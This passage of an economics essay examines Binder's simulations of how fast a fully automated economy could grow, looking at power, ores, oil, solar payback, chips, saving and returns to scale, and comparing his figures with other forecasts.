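Machinery and primary metals double within months. The US makes so little of them, compared with what rapid growth requires, that diverting a small amount of materials and capacity to them makes a large difference. Power is harder to expand. It is already a large part of the economy, and households keep using their share, so there is little to divert. New power stations also need a lot of capital per unit of output. Longer hours help less too, because utilities already operate about 140 hours a week in Binder's data, compared with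 40 for construction.

Scrapping existing assets would save a few months at most, even with implausibly high recovery of the parts. The US has about $50 trillion in buildings and equipment, but most of it either serves current consumption or is housing and similar assets of little use for building factories. Robots are not the constraint. At emergency utilization, their number passes 20 million around the fourth year. Binder compares this with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

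### Construction delays

These times assume no construction delays. Binder considers an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic, which lengthens the first doubling at emergency utilization from 2.4 years to about 4. A one-year delay lengthens it to 5.6 years.

Electricity projects currently take much longer. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, new power plants typically take several years, high-voltage lines seven to ten years or more, and delivery of a large transformer two to four years. The wait for transformers is partly due to full order books, and the simulated economy would shorten it by building more transformer factories. But robots do nothing to speed up the permits and lawsuits that also cause delays. Binder applies the same delay to every industry in these tests, so they don't show what would happen if factories were built quickly but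 power lines were not. Since power is already the slowest part of the transition, his four-year figure probably depends on governments approving power projects far faster than they do now.

### A planner with perfect foresight

The turnpike theorems describe the best possible path, and the simulation computes one. The simulation's planner knows every recipe and delay in advance and never builds a factory in the wrong place. Real investors would have to guess which industries will be short of capacity in three years. High prices for scarce machines would guide them, but the robot economy shows how quickly a small error in proportions can lead to idle stock.

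Binder also instructs the planner to finish with as much capacity as possible in the proportions of the ray. The economy therefore reaches the ray partly because the planner is told to aim for it, and the informative result is how long it takes. A planner who cared only about electricity could presumably double it somewhat sooner.

The other large assumption is that machines can do every job from the first day. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that rapid industrial growth will start after AI has begun to speed up its own development, and will at first be slower than that process. Automation of physical work would then lag behind automation of mental work, and factories would still need people for some time. Binder acknowledges that investors may be slow to react and that early automated construction may take longer. He adds that an economy approaching full automation would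 already have shifted towards making robots and machinery, which would shorten the transition. He models neither effect, so the simulated years are best counted from the point when full automation is both available and widely understood.

### How much people would consume

A standard result in economics, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928, gives the growth that people would choose if they weighed present against future consumption:

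growth = (von Neumann rate − discount rate) ÷ elasticity of marginal utility

The discount rate measures how much less people value a benefit for coming a year later. The elasticity measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people consume more. At an elasticity of 1.5, a person who consumes 1% more values the next dollar 1.5% less. On the best path, people gain nothing by shifting a dollar of consumption between this year and next, so the value of an extra dollar must fall at the rate of return minus the discount rate. Consumption must therefore grow at that difference divided by the elasticity.

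Binder reports that saving of this kind lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year at emergency utilization, and from 0.95 to 0.57 if plants run nonstop. These figures fit a discount rate of 0.10 and an elasticity of 1.5, for which the formula gives 0.33 and 0.57, a match to within rounding. At 0.32 a year, the economy doubles every 2.2 years and reinvests a little over half of its net income. Most estimates of the elasticity lie between 1 and 2, which with the same discount rate gives growth between 0.49 and 0.25 at emergency utilization.

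Binder tries fixed saving rates for the transition because he does not trust any one theory of saving. The planner may invest at most a given share of GDP, and must invest less if consumption would otherwise fall below today's level. The table shows the number of years until utilities output first doubles, at emergency utilization.

| Share of GDP invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
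|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| At most 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| At most 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Saving more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Binder concludes that the first doubling would take four to five years in the most plausible cases. He describes 30% as roughly today's saving rate, but by his own figures private investment is only about 18% of American GDP. His 20% case is closer to that, and in it the first doubling takes just under six years even without delays. At saving rates of 60% to 80%, consumption starts lower but overtakes that of the low-saving paths within a few years.

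### Whether human demand limits growth

A reader of Binder's first part objected that firms make things only to meet, directly or indirectly, what people want. Nobody wants a new car every other day, so while humans remain in control, the economy should grow only as fast as their wants. In Ramsey's formula, this means a very high elasticity. At an elasticity of 10, with the other numbers unchanged, people would choose growth of about 5% a year even though capital could grow at a rate of 0.59 a year. The usual estimates of 1 to 2 come from ordinary changes in income, and nobody knows whether they would hold for people whose income had risen tenfold in a decade.

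Binder replies that growth depends on competition as well as on what people want to consume, since firms compete for market share and states compete for power. If two countries start out equal and can each grow at 0.8 a year, one that reinvests everything will be more than twice as large after two years as one that reinvests half. Forethought likewise expects that a nation leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Another reader pointed out that an arms race has no natural upper limit on cost. The objector answered that arms races are a special case, not the normal continuation of today's economy.

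Rivalry of this kind is an additional assumption, as the objector says, but it need not involve many people. Suppose the owners of 1% of all capital reinvest everything and their capital grows at 0.59 a year, while everyone else has enough and stops expanding. The first group would own as much capital as everyone else combined in about eight years. If everyone else's capital kept growing at 0.32 a year, this would take about 17 years. Satisfied demand would keep growth slow only if nearly every owner were satisfied or governments stopped the others from expanding.

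## Whether every input can be reproduced

Reinvestment produces growth only if the economy can make more of every essential input. The small robot economy stopped growing once each machine needed an hour of work from a fixed supply of people. In a real automated economy, the inputs most likely to run short are ores, energy, advanced chips and any work that machines cannot do.

### Ores

Ricardo remarked that profits would never fall if fresh fertile land came with every addition to capital, but they do fall if each addition has to use worse land. Mining has the same problem, because companies dig the best deposits first. When ore contains half as much metal, they have to process twice as much rock for each ton of metal, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that they also need twice as much mining equipment.

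Copper is the bulk metal most likely to limit growth. The ore that miners dig contained about 2% copper on average in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's equipment would require roughly as much new copper as people have mined in all of history.

| Size of economy | Copper content of the ore | Mining capital per ton of copper |
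|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | 1.4 times today's |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary minerals instead of forming separate grains. Extracting them means breaking down the whole rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium ore is abundant, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current, but weighs half as much. Iron, which a machine-building economy needs most, would take no more than 1.4 times as much mining capital in an economy ten times the size.

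Metal mining is such a small part of the economy that even large increases in its costs would barely slow growth. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much capital, the growth rate at emergency utilization would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. The increases in metal costs that Binder considers realistic for the first several doublings would lower the growth rate by about 0.02. He calls even this an overestimate, because manufacturers could use less of the costlier metals or replace them. But his estimates stop at an economy ten times today's size, which would take a little over three years to reach if the economy doubled every year, so they are good evidence about those first years but little evidence about the decade after.

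### Oil and electricity

The economy burns most of its oil, so it has to keep extracting more even when it is not growing. It has already used about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of equipment and buildings would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel burned during the expansion. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than the recoverable oil that remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger, and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

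If all mining, including oil and gas, needed twice as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.70. It would be 0.50 if mining needed five times as much, and 0.32 if it needed ten times as much. Binder's main estimate uses 0.70, which is meant to cover both poorer ores and a replacement for fossil fuels.

His separate calculation for an all-electric economy gives less favourable results. It replaces fuel with a third as much energy as electricity, since electric motors waste less than engines. This raises electricity demand by 42%. The table shows growth rates at emergency utilization with central labour costs and no construction delays.

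| Source of electricity | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The 0.70 in the main estimate is close to the figure for solar panels with no storage. Factories that run around the clock need power at night, and Binder accepts that even four hours of batteries would not be enough. His main estimate of the growth rate, 0.59 a year (a doubling time of 1.2 years), is therefore too high for an economy that runs on today's methods without fossil fuels. In his later article, Binder puts that economy's doubling time closer to two years than one, which fits these figures better.

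### How fast a power system could copy itself

In Part 4 of the series, Binder asks how far better technology could speed up energy production. He uses the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if they required no other inputs, such panels could multiply at a rate of at most 0.1 a day, so doubling would take at least 6.9 days. If the payback time is T, the economy's growth rate g cannot exceed 1/T.

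With the 2017 recipes and utility-scale solar panels, the payback time is 1.57 years, so growth cannot exceed 0.64 a year. This calculation ignores construction delays and equipment that exists only for human staff. The whole economy grows at 0.48 a year, compared with 1.15 if it keeps using fossil fuels. Solar power therefore limits growth more than any other industry does.

Today's panels need so much material partly because they have to last 25 years. Binder designs a system to last one year. Its panels are thin plastic films, coated with light-absorbing crystals called perovskites, that robots roll out and staple to the ground. Cheap iron-air batteries store electricity for the night, and power lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. This system would generate as much energy in 10.4 days as it took to build.

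The factories that make it also take energy to build. In an economy growing at rate g, the average machine has been running for only 1/g, so it has had little time to repay the energy spent on it. Binder adds this cost to the payback time, measured in days:

T = 10.4 + 154g

The factories raise the payback time, T, to about 19 days. Setting g = 1/T gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, which lengthens the doubling time from 7 days to 13. The time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. It ranges from 9 to 23 days across his four designs, and slow transport between factories could extend it to about a month.

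These are limits on how fast energy production could grow, and other industries would slow the economy long before it reached them. Binder calculates that free energy would raise the growth rate under current methods only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, at which the economy would double every five and a half months. Steel and machine tools would then limit growth. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to speed up than energy because their supply chains are much longer.

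The design is also unproven. Nobody makes these perovskite panels at scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours but not for a full year. Claude estimated the factories' size and construction time.

Even a perfect design would run out of land. Covering all the world's land with these panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 330 times today's 18. Reaching that limit would take a little over eight doublings, or about four and a half months at 16 days per doubling and ten years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year. Sunlit land is a fixed input, as land was for Ricardo, though nuclear power could extend growth beyond this limit.

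### Chips

One reader of Binder's first part thought that advanced chips might be the main obstacle. Chip production is so complex and has such long lead times that more spending might not be enough to double it every year. The shortage might only appear after several doublings.

In a reply posted as djbinder, Binder said that an economy can make up for long lead times by expanding the industry that has them. According to *why agi may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a leading-edge chip factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. If chip output doubles every year and a factory takes three years to build, capacity must grow eightfold in that time, so the factories under construction must have seven times the capacity of those in operation. If builders use materials evenly over the three years, the wait makes each factory about 3.4 times as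 costly as one built instantly. The economy could afford this because data centres make up only 0.5% of output on the von Neumann ray.

But an input can be cheap and still stop growth if its supply cannot rise. Each chip factory contains hundreds or thousands of specialised machines, and their makers would have to double production every year too. Binder's 398 industries are too broad to show whether those makers could. He also concedes that growth could slow a lot if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as he assumes, though he expects such costs to fall quickly.

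*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed might not speed up chip production much. Such AI falls short of full automation. Robots could eventually build the factories and tools too, so the argument applies mainly to the years before they can.

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people will limit chip-making capacity over the next decade, although they think a large expansion is plausible. Full automation would remove that shortage. The difficulty of expanding chip production is therefore a serious reason to expect growth to start slowly, but a weaker reason to expect it to be held back permanently.

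### Work that only people can do

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. In the paper's model, production needs many different tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. As automated tasks become cheap, the remaining human tasks take a growing share of spending and determine how fast the economy grows. Growth can then stay moderate even if automation is nearly complete. Economists call this the bottleneck or "weak links" argument.

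A simple version shows how strong the effect can be. Let K be the amount of automated work and L the amount of human work, both equal to 1 today, and let output Y be given by

1/Y = 0.95/K + 0.05/L

If L stays at 1, a 20-fold increase in K raises output about tenfold, and a 100-fold increase raises it about 17-fold. Output can never rise more than 20-fold, however many machines there are.

Von Neumann's processes are even less flexible. They use inputs in fixed proportions, so extra steel cannot make up for missing electricity. But poor substitution slows growth only when the economy cannot make more of one of the inputs.

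To limit growth, the human task must also be essential to making machines. Binder points out that physical growth does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. Their work would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but factories could keep multiplying without it, just as the robot economy could keep doubling without grain.

For tasks that factories do need, Binder argues instead that if people must still do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. This is right if every task takes the same amount of work and everyone can do the remaining task. But 20-fold growth is 4.3 doublings, which take about five years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year. After that, production can grow no faster than the human workforce. If only one task in 100 needs people, growth at that rate lasts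 about eight years. If one in 20 needs people but only a quarter of workers can learn it, production can grow only fivefold.

Binder expects that someone will have automated the last tasks by then. This is plausible, especially since an inefficient substitute would do: the robot economy still grew by a factor of 1.73 per period when extra robots did the hour of human work inefficiently. But his reply depends on new technology, which his growth calculation otherwise excludes. Without new technology, the 20-fold figure shows that having only a few human tasks left would delay the limit by years but would not remove it.

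### Returns to scale

Samuel Hammond makes a more general objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a response to earlier forecasts by Tom Davidson and by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Those forecasts use models in which output is proportional to capital once machines replace workers. Growth eventually fades if output rises even slightly less than in proportion to capital, and speeds up without limit if output rises slightly more. Hammond doubts that the real economy would stay on this "knife edge".

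Von Neumann also assumed that twice the inputs give twice the outputs, so the objection applies to him too. To see how much it matters, suppose that output after materials and replacement varies as capital to the power *a*. If the economy reinvests all of it, the growth rate of capital is

g = g₀K^(a−1)

where K is capital relative to today's and g₀ is the initial growth rate. Ten doublings make capital 1,024 times larger. With *a* at 0.95, this cuts the growth rate to 71% of what it was at the start, and with *a* at 0.8 it cuts it to 25%. The table starts from 0.59 a year.

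| Power *a* | Growth rate after ten doublings | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 25.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.42 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 11.7 |
| 1.05 | 0.83 | 9.9 |

Hammond is right about the very long run, but growth can be fast for a decade or two without exactly constant returns. With returns to scale of 0.95, the economy still becomes a thousand times larger in 14 years. At 0.8 the slowdown is serious, and the last doubling before the economy reaches that size takes more than four years.

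The power would be less than 1 only if some input were left uncopied, since a second factory with the same machines, robots and suppliers should produce as much as the first. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy, includes the same argument for a whole economy, that copying every production process doubles output. In the standard growth model, the power is 0.95 when a fixed input, such as land, earns 5% of all income. Mining is only about 1% of output today, but its share would rise as ores ran out, and good sites for solar panels would become expensive too.

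Hammond gives the example of Qatar, where migrant workers are so plentiful that one more adds very little to output. But Qatar adds workers without adding machines, buildings and power in proportion, while an economy on the von Neumann ray expands all of these inputs together. The example therefore shows what happens when some inputs do not grow with the rest.

### Constant and accelerating growth

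With fixed recipes, the economy grows very fast along the von Neumann ray, but at a constant rate. That rate can keep rising only if technology improves. Ideas have an advantage over machines because every factory can use the same design at once. Doubling all the factories doubles output, and better designs raise it further.

Hammond describes how Erdil and Besiroglu derive a condition for acceleration from this. They use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by 0.32%. If AI does the research, the number of researchers can grow along with capital. Output then varies as capital to the power α + 0.32, where α is the exponent without new ideas. Growth accelerates if this sum exceeds 1, so α needs only to exceed 0.68.

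Hammond expects the 0.32 to fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the US halves every 13 years. This is good evidence against endless acceleration, but not against von Neumann's kind of growth, which needs no research. If α is 1 and new ideas add nothing, the economy keeps growing at its original rate.

With a power of 1.05 and the same starting rate of 0.59, capital would become infinite after about 34 years if growth kept accelerating. Some fixed input would have to stop growth before then.

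Other models of full automation also give fast growth. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production can raise growth sharply even if research does not speed up. Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. Both results support Binder's conclusion about what would follow from full automation, but these researchers, like Binder, assume full automation. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model the automation of research, which could make growth accelerate.

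In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warned against high confidence because the prediction applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are much more sceptical about the near future. They are very optimistic about AI's capabilities but think GDP growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and consider 4–5% more reasonable. They make no prediction for 2080 or 2100.

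Part of the gap comes from how growth is measured. Binder forecasts physical output and does not convert it to GDP, because prices would change so much. To calculate GDP growth, statisticians weight each industry's growth by its share of spending. If people spent most of their money on human services, the number of machines could double every year while GDP grew slowly. The two growth rates would be much closer if nearly all spending went to new factories.

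The forecasts could still conflict if full automation arrived in the early 2030s, because Binder's first doubling in four to five years would mean average growth of 15–19% a year within the period that Moll and Imas cover. The forecasts could both be right if full automation arrived much later. Binder says nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will come in 2030 or 2050.
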